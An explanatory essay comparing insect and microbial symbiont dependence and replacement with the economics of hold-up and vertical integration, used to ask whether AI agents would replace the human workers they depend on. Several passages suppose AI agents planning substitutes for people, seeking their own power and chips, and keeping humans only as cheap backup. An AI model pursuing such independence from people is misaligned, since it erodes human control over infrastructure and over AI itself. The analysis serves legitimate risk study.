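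The partnership has other disadvantages for the host. Aphids are prone to bacterial infections, and they lack many of the immune genes that other insects use against bacteria, possibly because losing those genes made it easier to house *Buchnera*. Heat that an aphid could survive can kill the *Buchnera* it needs.

Long dependence alone doesn't cause this decay. Earthworms inherit an ancient bacterial partner from both parents, so different strains can meet and exchange genes. The bacterium still takes up foreign DNA, and its genome has not shrunk.

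### The smallest bacterial genomes

The decay is extreme in planthoppers, another group of sap-feeding insects. In *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses*, Michalik, Franco and colleagues (2026) examined DNA from 149 species. Many of these species carry two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Vidania*, that have been evolving alongside planthoppers for about 263 million years.

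The smallest *Vidania* genome has 50,141 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. The smallest bacterial genome known before it had about 108,000, and the smallest that scientists have designed for a bacterium able to grow on its own has 531,000. The ancestor of today's *Vidania* had at least 169 protein-coding genes with known functions and could make seven amino acids. The strain with the smallest genome has 68 such genes and makes only phenylalanine, an amino acid that insects use to harden their outer covering. The genome of a second strain, found in distantly related planthoppers, shrank independently to 52,460 base pairs and kept almost the same genes.

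Michalik and colleagues found no sign that any lineage had gained a gene. The rate of gene loss varied widely. Some of the bacteria lost less than 5% of their ancestral genes in all that time, while *Vidania* lost 49 genes on a single branch. Of the five branches where *Vidania* lost the most genes, four had also lost *Sulcia* completely.

Michalik and colleagues think two kinds of change set off the largest losses. Some planthoppers acquired new microbes that could make the same nutrients. The two species with the smallest *Vidania* genomes, for example, carry other bacteria with nearly complete sets of genes for making amino acids. Other planthoppers changed their way of life. For example, the young of some eat fungi instead of sap, and one species moved into caves.

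This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is that the changes occurred on the same branches of a family tree, which doesn't show which came first. The researchers looked in the cave species for another source of the nine amino acids that its *Vidania* can't make, but didn't find one.

If the explanation is right, a bacterium keeps an ability for as long as its host has no other source. A second supplier makes it easier for the host to leave and also lets the first lose abilities until it has little left to offer. The partnership may then settle at a smaller size, or host and bacterium may decline together until both die out. The host may also stop needing the bacterium, or replace it with a newcomer, as some cicadas and aphids have done.

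### Ten years without a host

Decay on this scale took millions of years, but the first steps can be quick. *Sodalis* is a bacterium that lives in tsetse flies and, unusually for an insect symbiont, can also grow in a laboratory. About half of its genes are already broken, compared with about 1% in free-living bacteria. In *Laboratory evolution drives continued genome degradation in the facultative tsetse symbiont* (2026), Pescod, Haines and colleagues grew one strain without flies for ten years, moving a sample to fresh food every 10 to 14 days.

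After about 10,000 generations, the strain had lost a stretch of 16,493 base pairs, about 0.4% of its genome. The stretch had contained 31 genes, 18 of which were already broken. One of the working genes helps make thiamine (vitamin B1), which is absent from the blood that tsetse flies eat but was plentiful in the laboratory food. Smaller mutations had damaged several other genes.

The experiment followed only one line of bacteria, so it can't show whether losing the thiamine gene was an advantage or an accident. Pescod and colleagues also compared the strain with a relative isolated at the same time, not with its frozen ancestor, so some of the differences may be older than the experiment. Still, ten years of easy supply were probably enough for the bacterium to lose an ability it would need again in a fly.

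### Partners that became part of the cell

Mitochondria have become even more dependent on their hosts than *Buchnera*. Most of their bacterial ancestors' genes have disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus, and the cell makes proteins from the genes that moved and sends them into the mitochondria. The cell in turn relies on mitochondria for energy that it once produced at its own outer membrane. Lynch and colleagues argue that this exchange of essential functions made the partnership permanent.

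Moving genes to the nucleus may also have stopped the decay. Bennett and Moran point out that most of the genes for copying a mitochondrion now belong to the host, so mitochondria have less scope to evolve faster copying at the host's expense. Female animals also tend not to pass on mitochondria with harmful mutations.

However, partners that can't separate don't necessarily benefit from being together. In the model that Lynch and colleagues built, neither side can live alone, and symbionts can evolve either to help their hosts or to exploit them. Let N be the number of hosts, K the number of symbionts in each, and m the chance that a host picks up a symbiont from outside in each generation. If selection on the relevant trait is equally strong in hosts and symbionts, helpful symbionts evolve only when

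N > K + 2mN.

With 1,000 symbionts per host and no movement between hosts, there must be more than 1,000 hosts. If a quarter of hosts pick up an outside symbiont in each generation, there must be more than 2,000. If half of them do, no number of hosts is enough. In many cases each side evolves to take what it can from the other, the gains cancel out, and the host ends up no better off than before. This result is theoretical, but Lynch and colleagues note that there is little direct evidence that both partners in such pairs gain.

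A much younger organelle shows that one partner can be irreversibly dependent while the other is not. In 2024, Tyler Coale and colleagues reported that a marine alga, *Braarudosphaera bigelowii*, has an organelle, which they named the nitroplast, that turns nitrogen from the air into a form the alga can use. It descends from a bacterium that has evolved with the alga and its relatives for about 91 million years, according to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*. The review *Living together* explains that the nitroplast counts as an organelle partly because it divides in step with the alga and imports many proteins that the alga makes.

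*Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* (Suzuki, Kawachi and colleagues, 2021) reports that one laboratory strain of the alga lost its nitroplast and kept growing. The nitroplast could not grow without the alga, because it lacks the genes for capturing carbon and for several other basic tasks. An alga that loses its nitroplast needs another source of nitrogen, so the loss would probably be a serious handicap in the open ocean, where nitrogen is scarce.

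Even mitochondria can be dispensable. In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has none, though its ancestors almost certainly had them. It lives where there is little oxygen and gets its energy by other means. Mitochondria usually also help assemble the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need, but *Monocercomonoides* does this with genes that its ancestors acquired from bacteria, probably before they lost their mitochondria.

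### Why one partner is often more trapped than the other

Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025) modelled how such lopsided dependence might arise in *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*. In their model, hosts and symbionts can reproduce alone or as a pair. The more either partner depends on the pair, the faster pairs multiply and the more slowly that partner multiplies alone. Symbionts become completely dependent first because they are more numerous and multiply faster, and so produce more mutations for selection to act on.

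How dependent the host then becomes is determined by how pairs break up and reproduce. If a pair can only separate into a living host and a living symbiont, selection on the host's dependence stops, and the host keeps some ability to live alone. If either partner can die inside the pair, the host may become completely dependent too. If paired hosts and symbionts can produce offspring that live alone, the host's dependence falls back to zero, but the symbiont still can't live without the host.

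The University of British Columbia article *Hostage situation or harmony?* describes *Euplotes*, a single-celled organism that needs a certain kind of bacterium to survive. It takes fresh bacteria from its surroundings and discards the old ones as they wear out. *Euplotes* therefore depends on that kind of bacterium but not on any particular one, much as an AI agent might need a power engineer but not a specific one.

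Leaving may also be harder for a partner that never had the ability it lacks. Hammer suggests, according to SciTechDaily, that hosts might sometimes recover from addiction by regaining a lost function. A plant that depends on bacteria for nitrogen has a harder problem, because no plant has ever been able to take nitrogen from the air by itself. Hammer says this idea needs more testing.

### Which partner would people be?

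AI systems resemble the symbiont in that they run inside infrastructure that people maintain, can't survive outside it, and change much faster than people do. The model that Athreya and colleagues used assumes that getting better at working together makes a partner worse at living alone. Under that assumption, the partner that evolves faster is the first to become trapped. The assumption may not hold for AI systems, because one that learned to run a human-built power station would probably get better at running one of its own.

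AI systems are also largely free of Muller's ratchet. If a model loses an ability when its developers retrain it, they can go back to a stored copy of the old version. They can also train a model to do something no earlier version could, whereas the bacteria in planthoppers seem only to have lost genes. There are still abilities AI has never had, such as making its own chips, which puts it in the position of Hammer's plant. Unlike the plant, though, an AI system can learn how its partners work by studying engineers, reading their manuals and experimenting.

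Planning could also keep AI agents from being trapped in dependence as aphids are, though they would still face a switching cost. Natural selection can't make an aphid worse off now so that its descendants can live without *Buchnera* later, and the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* seem to have acquired their substitute by luck. AI agents, or the companies that own them, could build a substitute on purpose, test it while the old system was still working, and then switch.

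Technicians make up for faults in data centres much as hosts make up for their partners' faults. While technicians are available to replace broken parts, engineers have less reason to design data centres that can repair themselves, and they may design each new generation of hardware on the assumption that people will be there to maintain it. This could deepen AI's dependence for a time, but engineers could redesign the hardware within years, and AI might do much of that work.

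People are more likely to lose abilities they already have. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, that fell to 22.4% when they worked without AI. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But like the bacteria in the laboratory, the doctors may have lost an ability because they no longer needed it all the time.

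Human skills are easier to recover than deleted genes, since people can learn from books, teachers and practice, but recovery can still be slow. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency in charge of the country's nuclear weapons had lost the knowledge needed to make a material called Fogbank. The agency had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. It eventually made Fogbank again, after spending $69 million on the problem and delaying the refurbishment of a warhead.

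If people had to run hospitals or power grids without AI at short notice, they might not have the years they would need to relearn how. They could then be unable to give up AI in practice, even if they could eventually recover every skill. AI agents might not depend on people in the same way. The agents could be like the alga, which can live without its nitroplast if it finds nitrogen elsewhere, and people like the nitroplast, which cannot live without the alga.

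## How have organisms replaced partners they could not live without?

An insect that depends completely on a microbe can survive losing it if something else takes over the microbe's work. Biologists call this symbiont replacement. It has happened many times in insects that live on sap or blood, and researchers can now reproduce parts of it in the laboratory. People who did essential work for AI agents would be in the microbe's position, so it matters how secure that position has been.

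### Cicadas that replaced a bacterium with a parasite

Young cicadas spend years underground, drinking sap from plant roots. Two kinds of bacteria living inside them supply the nutrients the sap lacks. *Sulcia*, which also lives in planthoppers, makes most of the missing amino acids. *Hodgkinia* makes two more, histidine and methionine, along with vitamins B2 and B12.

*Hodgkinia* is an extreme case of genome decay. In some cicadas it has split into several types of cell that have each lost different genes, so none can survive without the others. *Unity Makes Strength* (Gil and Latorre, 2019) reports that such splits have happened at least six times in the last 4 million years in one group of South American cicadas, leaving two to six types in a single insect. In the long-lived *Magicicada* of North America, the genome has broken up into many small circles of DNA with only a few genes each.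 Researchers have sequenced 39 of these circles from one species. Cicada eggs still seem to receive a full set of cell types, but each extra piece adds another that could be lost.

*Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues, 2018) shows that yeast-like fungi can then replace *Hodgkinia*. The researchers examined 219 cicadas from 24 of Japan's 35 species. All 24 species had *Sulcia*, but only nine had *Hodgkinia*, which appeared to be fragmented in all six of the species whose bacteria they sequenced in detail. The other 15 species carried the fungi, and no cicada had both *Hodgkinia* and a fungus. In the species they checked under the microscope, the fungi were also in the developing eggs, packed into a ball with *Sulcia*, so mothers evidently pass them on.

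These fungi belong to *Ophiocordyceps*, a group known for infecting and killing insects. In Matsuura and colleagues' family tree, several fungi that still kill cicadas sit among or right beside the ones that live in cicadas as partners. The simplest history that fits the tree has three replacements of *Hodgkinia* by a fungus and three of one fungus by another. These are minimum counts, and *Dataset for co-phylogenetic analysis of Cicadas and their symbionts* (2025) reports higher ones, with at least seven losses of *Hodgkinia* and at least 18 replacements of one fungus by another.

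A deadly parasite could plausibly become a partner. Before these fungi kill an insect, they multiply in its blood as yeast-like cells that look much like the ones in healthy cicadas. Matsuura and colleagues suggest that some strains became mild enough to stay at that stage. A strain would also have had to get into the eggs, which they consider a substantial obstacle.

To find out whether a fungus could replace *Hodgkinia*, researchers tried to grow the fungi of six cicada species outside the insects and succeeded with one. Its genes suggest that it can do everything *Hodgkinia* did and more. The fungus has about 7,000 protein-coding genes, whereas *Hodgkinia* has fewer than 200. The fungus's genes include those for making B vitamins and every amino acid, including histidine and methionine.

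But genes show what the fungus can make, not how much of it reaches the cicada. This fungus may also be unusual, since its ability to grow outside the insect suggests that it joined its host recently. The fungi that did not grow may have lost some of these genes.

Every species had kept *Sulcia*, even though it also looks unnecessary if the fungus can make all the amino acids. Some planthoppers, however, have lost it. *Variable organization of symbiont-containing tissue across planthoppers hosting different heritable endosymbionts* (Michalik, Castillo Franco and colleagues, 2023) covers 44 species, 34 of which carried the ancient bacterium *Vidania*. The other ten had lost both *Vidania* and *Sulcia* and carried fungi instead.

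### How often do such partnerships end?

Aphids have replaced their partner *Buchnera* far less often. Nearly every species still has it, and in 2019 Gil and Latorre knew of only two replacements. A yeast-like fungus has replaced it in a group of Asian aphids called the Cerataphidini, and a bacterium called *Skilesia alterna* has replaced it in the genus *Geopemphigus*. Both newcomers have the genes to make the nutrients that *Buchnera* supplied. *Skilesia*'s genome already shows signs of decay, so the bacterium may in time become as unreliable as *Buchnera*.

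Plants also rarely give up their oldest partners, the fungi in their roots. In 2018 Gijsbert Werner and colleagues traced this partnership across the family tree of seed plants and found about 25 separate cases in which plants had abandoned it completely. The loss was stable only in plants that had another partner in their roots or had evolved another way to get nutrients, such as trapping insects or drawing them from other plants.

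Megan Frederickson, who worked with Weyl on the comparison of punishment and feedback, argued in a 2017 article that mutualisms are not on the verge of breakdown. Biologists often assume they are, fearing that cheats will ruin them, but she thought the evidence for this was weak.

A mutualism can be very stable while the organism on one side of it changes, so its survival is not necessarily good for each partner. A cicada that has replaced its *Hodgkinia* bacteria with a fungus is still in a mutualism, and someone counting breakdowns might well record it as a success.

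The counts also leave out failures, because they come from surveys of living species. An insect lineage that lost its partner and found no substitute would have died out.

Aphids and cicadas probably differ because of the condition of their old partners and the availability of new ones. The cicadas' *Hodgkinia* has decayed further than the aphids' *Buchnera*, and young cicadas spend years in damp soil full of fungi. Of about 240 species of *Ophiocordyceps* and related fungi described from Japan, more than 30 attack cicadas. Neither explanation is proven, but both could apply, since a host with a failing partner and many possible substitutes would benefit from switching and have more chances to do so.

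### Replacing a partner on purpose

In 2015 Nancy Moran and Yueli Yun replaced the *Buchnera* in pea aphids with *Buchnera* from another strain of the same species. They used a brief stage when some of a mother's bacteria float outside her cells before entering the embryos. They kept the aphids at 35°C for four hours to reduce the number of native bacteria, then injected the new ones. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Always and Forever*, Moran thought success was unlikely, but the swap worked within "a few short months". The swap also showed that one strain of *Buchnera* makes its host more tolerant of heat.

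This was only a change of supplier, because the new bacteria came from the same species and had the same role in their old host. The AI equivalent would be replacing one team of power engineers with another.

A new partner from a different species has to do more to replace the old one. *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* (Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) lists four requirements. The new microbe must survive in the host and get into its offspring, the old microbe must disappear, and the host must gain a net benefit from the new microbe, which takes over the old one's role.

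Krüsemer and colleagues studied the saw-toothed grain beetle, a pest of stored food. Its native bacterium, *Shikimatogenerans*, makes an ingredient of tyrosine, which the beetle needs to build and darken its hard outer covering. The researchers injected about 6,000 cells of another bacterium, *Sodalis praecaptivus*, into each of several hundred females and gave a similar number salt water. They then followed the infected beetles' descendants for three generations.

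*Sodalis* spread through the beetles' bodies and passed from mothers to offspring with about 94% efficiency. It also invaded the organs that house the native bacterium, whose cells became swollen and misshapen. In the first generation of offspring, two of the 12 infected beetles examined had no detectable native bacteria. By the third generation, all six infected beetles had lost them, while the uninfected beetles still had theirs. Six is a small sample, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

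The beetles did not benefit from the change. About 80% of the uninfected females survived for 80 days, but over half of the infected ones had died by day 50 and almost none reached day 80. Infected females also had fewer offspring, and these were paler, probably because they were short of tyrosine. *Sodalis* met the first three requirements but not the fourth.

So *Sodalis* didn't displace the native bacterium, *Shikimatogenerans*, by being a better supplier. Krüsemer and colleagues think it competed with *Shikimatogenerans* for nutrients, and that the beetle's immune response to *Sodalis* may have done further damage. *Shikimatogenerans* has lost most of the genes that bacteria use to respond to changes, and its gene activity barely changed when *Sodalis* arrived.

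The beetles could survive the loss because they don't strictly need *Shikimatogenerans* in a laboratory, where the air is humid enough and there are no predators. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a host can lose an old partner, but not how a host survives losing one it can't live without.

Automation could go wrong in a similar way. If machines replaced technicians but couldn't do everything the technicians did, AI systems would be worse off. Companies might not notice until a rare fault required the skills of someone who had left the industry years before.

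In an earlier experiment with maize weevils, which Krüsemer and colleagues mention, researchers dealt with the fourth requirement by engineering *Sodalis praecaptivus* to make and release extra tyrosine. The engineered bacterium could replace the weevils' own symbiont and do its work. Of all these cases, this is the closest to building robots to take over a particular human job.

### Where replacements come from

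Bed bugs live on blood, which is short of B vitamins, and depend on bacteria to supply them. Hypša, Martinů and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic but constrained*, studied bacteria from 13 species of bed bug and their relatives. They concluded that these insects had acquired symbionts at least 16 separate times. Just three of the many kinds of bacteria an insect might encounter accounted for 14 of those 16 acquisitions: *Wolbachia* for eight, *Symbiopectobacterium* for four and *Sodalis* for two.

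Some bed bugs carry two or more of these bacteria at once, so not every acquisition was a replacement. But in three species from one subfamily, *Symbiopectobacterium* was the only symbiont, with no trace of *Wolbachia*. In the common bed bug, *Wolbachia* is essential and *Symbiopectobacterium* seems to be optional.

The vitamins supplied seem to stay the same when one symbiont replaces another. All the symbionts whose genomes were complete enough to analyse seem able to make riboflavin (vitamin B2), whichever group they belong to. *Symbiopectobacterium* has kept the genes for making another vitamin, biotin, in the three host species where it lives alone, but has lost them in two where *Wolbachia* makes biotin.

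*Sodalis* and its relatives also turn up repeatedly in other insects. *Evolutionary dynamics of obligate endosymbiosis in the psyllid genus Cacopsylla* (Corretto, Starhova and colleagues, 2025) reports one in a psyllid that lacks an ancient symbiont its relatives have. Gil and Latorre list others in spittlebugs and mealybugs. These bacteria are good candidates for replacement partners because they can already survive inside insects and get into their eggs. But the strain that spread so well in grain beetles passes to fewer offspring in weevils, and to none in fruit flies.

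For AI agents, too, the most likely replacements for people are those already working in the same places, such as the robots and control software in factories and power stations. A job that no existing machine comes close to doing should be safe for longer. But engineers can design a machine for such a job, whereas an insect can only use what it happens to encounter.

### Three ways out of dependence

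A host can stop depending on an old partner by taking on a new one, as the cicadas did. It can also rely on a second partner it already has, if that partner can do the first one's work, or gain the ability to do the work itself.

Pea aphids are an example of the second way out. Some of them carry *Serratia*, a bacterium that helps them survive heat but that they can normally live without. Koga, Tsuchida and Fukatsu reported in *Changing partners in an obligate symbiosis* that *Serratia* can also make up for the loss of *Buchnera*. When they killed the *Buchnera* with antibiotics, *Serratia* moved into the cells *Buchnera* had occupied, and the aphids survived and reproduced.

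An extra partner doesn't always make the first one redundant. In the cedar aphid, *Buchnera* has lost most of the genes for making the amino acid tryptophan. It can still make an early ingredient, which *Serratia* turns into tryptophan. This *Serratia* has lost the genes for making the ingredient itself, so the aphid now needs both bacteria. *Diversity and genomics of bacteriome-associated symbionts in treehopper Darthula hardwickii* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler division of labour, in which a fungus seems to make the tryptophan that the old bacterium no longer can.

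In the subfamily that includes the cedar aphid, the extra partner is usually the one that has been replaced. Gil and Latorre report at least six such replacements, while *Buchnera* has stayed. An old partner that does only part of a job can apparently outlast several newer ones that do the rest.

People and AI systems could come to depend on each other in the same way. If Google's technicians forgot how to diagnose faults because AI did it for them, and the AI still could not do physical repairs, a data centre would need both. This dependence would protect technicians' jobs while the physical work was hard to automate, but it would also give companies a clearly defined task to automate next.

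The third route is harder to document in insects. Krüsemer and colleagues note that a host may no longer need a symbiont if it acquires the necessary genes, for example from other bacteria. *Monocercomonoides* did something like this, probably before it lost its mitochondria. Some plants that lost their root fungi also became better at getting nutrients themselves. They grow dense clusters of small roots that release acids, which free phosphorus from the soil.

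A host whose diet changes may also stop needing the nutrient or start getting enough of it from food. The symbiont then loses its role without being replaced.

A host that replaces its partner or gains a backup still depends on another organism. A cicada that has replaced *Hodgkinia* with a fungus still can't make histidine, and losing the fungus would harm it. A host stops depending on a supplier only when it can do the supplier's work itself or no longer needs that work done.

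AI agents could likewise stop depending on people but still depend on other AIs. Suppose one AI lineage came to control all the robots that maintain power stations. Other lineages would no longer need human power workers, but they would need that lineage, which could charge them a high price or cut them off. They might then have a reason to cooperate with it or to train their own robots. The human workers would be no more needed than if every lineage had learned to do the work itself.

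One exception is that an AI lineage worried about relying on a rival might keep some human workers as a backup, much as pea aphids carry *Serratia*. It would probably keep only a small number, and only while they were cheaper or more trustworthy than another set of robots.

### Months instead of millions of years

In nature, partnerships like these usually last for tens of millions of years, but researchers have replaced or eliminated ancient symbionts within a few insect generations. The swap itself can evidently be fast, but in nature it takes a long time for a suitable substitute to turn up in the right host and become useful to it.

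Even that last step may not always be slow. Krüsemer and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single mutation in either of two genes turned the gut bacterium *E. coli* into a helpful partner for stink bugs. They think *Sodalis* could also evolve to benefit grain beetles, since it can spread only if its host lives long enough to reproduce, but nobody knows how long that would take.

Companies, unlike aphids, can plan a replacement, so low rates of breakdown in nature are poor evidence that AI agents would depend on people for a long time. An old partner can also remain for a while alongside its successor. Gil and Latorre describe leafhoppers that carry both an old bacterium and the kind of fungus that has replaced it in related species. Similarly, if people and robots worked together in a power station for ten years, we could not tell from that alone whether the station still needed the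 people.

Biological replacement is faster in one respect, though, because a microbe copies itself inside its new host. Krüsemer and colleagues injected about 6,000 *Sodalis* cells into a beetle, and a week later the beetle contained roughly 15 million copies of one *Sodalis* gene, which suggests about 11 doublings. AI software can spread at least that fast, but something has to build each robot. A robot workforce that doubled every year would take 11 years to grow by the same factor.

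## Would dependence on human suppliers push AI agents to supply themselves?

A firm that distrusts its supplier can start making the supply itself. Economists explain much of this behaviour by hold-up, in which a firm makes an investment that is worth less outside its relationship with a partner, and the partner then uses this to force better terms. If AI agents feared hold-up by people, they might want their own power stations and chip factories. Their dependence would then tie them to people while also giving them a reason to leave.

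### How hold-up works

Suppose a factory to serve a single customer costs a supplier 100 to build. The output is worth 130 to that customer and 40 to anyone else, so building it would create a gain of 30. But once the supplier has spent the 100, the customer can renegotiate the price. If they fail to agree, the supplier sells elsewhere for 40 and the customer gets nothing. Agreement adds 90, and if they split that equally, the supplier gets 40 + 45 = 85. A supplier that expects this won't build, because it would lose 15. It would need two-thirds of the 90 to break even.

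In the printing-press example from Klein and colleagues, the publisher could claim that business was bad and push the price down towards what the next most interested publisher would pay. The owner of the press could also hold up the publisher by claiming breakdowns, which are hard to disprove in court, and a newspaper can't wait for a legal dispute to be settled. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who plan further ahead and can use a printer anywhere in the country, generally don't.

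Oliver Williamson developed the same idea in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A buyer may have many possible suppliers at first, but once one of them has invested in the relationship and learned the work, the others can't compete with it on equal terms. Contracts can't cover everything that might happen later. One remedy is vertical integration, in which the buyer makes the input itself or owns the company that does.

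A party that fears hold-up may also avoid committing itself. Klein and colleagues expected such firms to make less specialised investments and to keep standby facilities that would otherwise be a waste of money. An AI agent might likewise lower its switching cost by learning to run on several kinds of chip and storing some power in batteries, long before it tried to own a power station.

### What ownership changes

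Grossman and Hart (1986) argue in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that buying a supplier changes who decides whatever the contract leaves open. If a printing contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press can refuse to do one unless the publisher pays more. A publisher that owns the press doesn't have this problem, but the people who work there are still self-interested. The printer has lost bargaining power and so has less reason to invest in the work.

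Suppose a factory manager can spend 12 on learning to run the factory better, which would raise its value by 20 with its present customer and by 10 with anyone else. If the two sides split the gains from agreement equally, a manager who owns the factory gets half of 20 plus half of 10, or 15, and makes the effort. If the customer owns the factory, the manager can't take the factory elsewhere and gets only half of the 20. That is less than 12, so the manager doesn't make the effort, and they lose an improvement worth 8 more than it would have cost.

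Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should own everything when its investment matters much more than the other firm's. If both investments matter, the two firms may do better to stay separate. Grossman and Hart found a similar pattern in American insurance. In property and casualty insurance, where good service keeps customers from switching, agents who owned their client lists brought in about 65% of premiums. In life insurance, where customers switch less and service matters less, such agents brought in about 12%.

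If an AI agent took over a power station, the station's engineers might stop looking for improvements. That would be a reason to leave humans in control of the station, but only as long as the engineers' ideas were valuable. In Grossman and Hart's model, one manager should own both firms if that manager can run them just as well alone.

### Do firms really integrate to avoid hold-up?

American power companies and coal mines have often made large investments that are useful only for trading with each other. Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 of their contracts and found that the two sides signed longer contracts when such investments mattered more. Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, reached largely the same conclusion for one of the main American coalfields. According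 to *Contract Renegotiation and Rent Re-distribution*, the average contract length fell from about 14 years in the early 1980s to 8 in the 1990s, while power companies gained more alternatives.

One weakness of these comparisons is that firms choose their investments and contracts together, so either could influence the other. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this by studying the 1990 amendment to the Clean Air Act, an outside change that affected how closely some power companies were tied to particular coal. The contracts those companies signed afterwards broadly fitted the theory.

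Evidence from other industries also suggests that dependence on suppliers can push buyers to supply themselves. Lafontaine and Slade (2007), in *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, reviewed 25 years of research. In all five studies of specialised equipment, firms were more likely to integrate when the equipment was more specialised, though the effect was statistically significant in only three. Six of seven studies of specialised skills found a significant effect in the same direction. Firms also tended to integrate when a late delivery could stop everything else, as in naval shipbuilding, and a data centre depends on electricity in a similar way.

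Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of the evidence "overwhelming", at least for manufacturers and their suppliers. They also acknowledge that many studies rely on managers' reports to measure specialisation, and that few can separate cause from effect. Bresnahan and Levin (2012) point out in *Vertical Integration and Market Structure* that very few studies connect integration to how well firms then perform. The evidence is therefore stronger on when firms integrate than on whether integrating benefits them.

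There is less direct evidence for Grossman and Hart's warning, but one study in Lafontaine and Slade's review fits it well. In that study, British manufacturers were less likely to integrate with suppliers that did a lot of research, the kind of effort a takeover could discourage.

### The quarrel over Fisher Body

The most famous example of hold-up, between General Motors and Fisher Body, may never have happened. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. According to Klein and colleagues, this protected Fisher's investment but left General Motors exposed when demand for closed cars rose sharply. Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly lines, and General Motors thought Fisher's prices were too high. General Motors found the arrangement intolerable by 1924 and took over the whole company in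 1926.

The economist Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article started this field, rejected the story in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). He points out that General Motors already owned 60% of Fisher Body and bought only the remaining 40% in 1926. He found that Fisher's plants were not far from the assembly lines, and he saw no evidence of hold-up. He also describes A. O. Smith, a supplier that made car frames hundreds of miles away with equipment designed for General Motors' cars. It stayed independent and had a good relationship with General Motors for decades.

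Freeland (2000) argues in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* that General Motors mainly wanted the Fisher brothers themselves, because of what they knew about making car bodies, and feared that they would leave. In his account, the hold-up came after the merger. The brothers were now employees, but General Motors still needed their knowledge, and they used that need to get better terms.

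According to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007), Benjamin Klein obtained a copy of the original 1919 contract and sent it to Coase, who responded with another attack. Benjamin Klein maintained that Fisher had held up General Motors in 1922, in a passage quoted in Peter Klein's *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007). *Fisher Body revisited* (Roider, 2006) presents a model that supports Benjamin Klein's view that rising demand was crucial.

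The coal contracts and the survey are much better evidence for the theory than this one disputed case. Freeland's version matters most for AI agents, because buying a factory doesn't give the buyer its workers' knowledge. In a similar example from Grossman and Hart, a client who buys a law firm with only one lawyer may be no better able than before to make that lawyer do extra work.

### Other protections against hold-up

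Integration is expensive, so firms often look for cheaper alternatives. A long contract can fix prices for decades, though someone has to enforce it. Coase learned from businessmen in 1932 that a customer can also buy the specialised equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant, which means the supplier loses little if the customer later leaves.

A customer can also pay a supplier enough to make good behaviour worthwhile. Suppose a supplier could gain 20 by holding up a customer once, after which the customer would leave. If the customer pays 3 a year more than the supplier could earn elsewhere, the extra is worth 30 at a discount rate of 10%, so the supplier gains more by behaving well. Klein and colleagues note that this fails if both sides know when the relationship will end, just as cooperation breaks down between AIs and people who know which round of trade is the last.

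A second supplier gives the customer an alternative. The customer may have to pay more, because each supplier produces less and both need to learn the job. But even a small order from the second supplier shows the first that the customer could buy more there.

Firms can also exchange hostages, an idea Williamson took from rulers who exchanged relatives to guarantee a treaty. A business hostage is anything valuable that a firm loses if it breaks the agreement. Klein and colleagues describe an ice-cream chain, Tastee-Freez, that made its franchisees buy all their equipment except one patented part, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. The equipment had little resale value without that part, so a franchisee who let standards slip could lose a lot. But the chain could have used the same threat against honest franchisees. The best hostage is therefore worth much more to the side that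 gives it than to the side that holds it.

AI agents would find some of these protections hard to use, because they couldn't sue in their own name if a power company broke a contract. That should make owning their power supply more attractive, although the law also prevents them from openly owning a power station. Giving AIs the right to make contracts might therefore make them more willing to keep depending on people.

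### AI companies' own chips and power

AI companies have recently used all these methods to get cheaper chips and faster access to electricity. Their decisions show how much integration costs and where it tends to stop, but not what AI agents would want, because humans run these companies.

Google has used AI chips of its own design since 2015, and Amazon and Microsoft design theirs too. In October 2025 OpenAI announced plans to design chips with Broadcom, enough to draw 10 gigawatts of power. Nvidia's prices are an obvious reason for companies to design their own chips. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue was about four times the direct cost of what it sold. Its high prices reflect market power more than hold-up, since it could charge them even to new customers. As Lafontaine and Slade explain, a firm that makes its own input avoids paying the supplier's mark-up.

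Designing chips takes people who are hard to replace. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Tesla was disbanding the team behind Dojo, its own AI supercomputer, after about 20 members left to join a start-up. Tesla planned to rely more on outside suppliers, though Elon Musk said in January 2026 that work on Dojo would resume. Tesla owned the project but could not keep the people, a problem General Motors had feared with the Fisher brothers.

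AI companies have mostly not integrated into chip manufacturing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips but rely on TSMC to make them. TSMC spent about $41 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, and a newcomer that spent as much would still lack its experience. AI companies are therefore most exposed to hold-up where integration is hardest, and they have largely accepted that risk.

Some AI companies have instead spread their risk across suppliers. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages that depend partly on how many chips OpenAI buys. The shares work rather like a hostage, because OpenAI loses the remaining ones if it stops buying.

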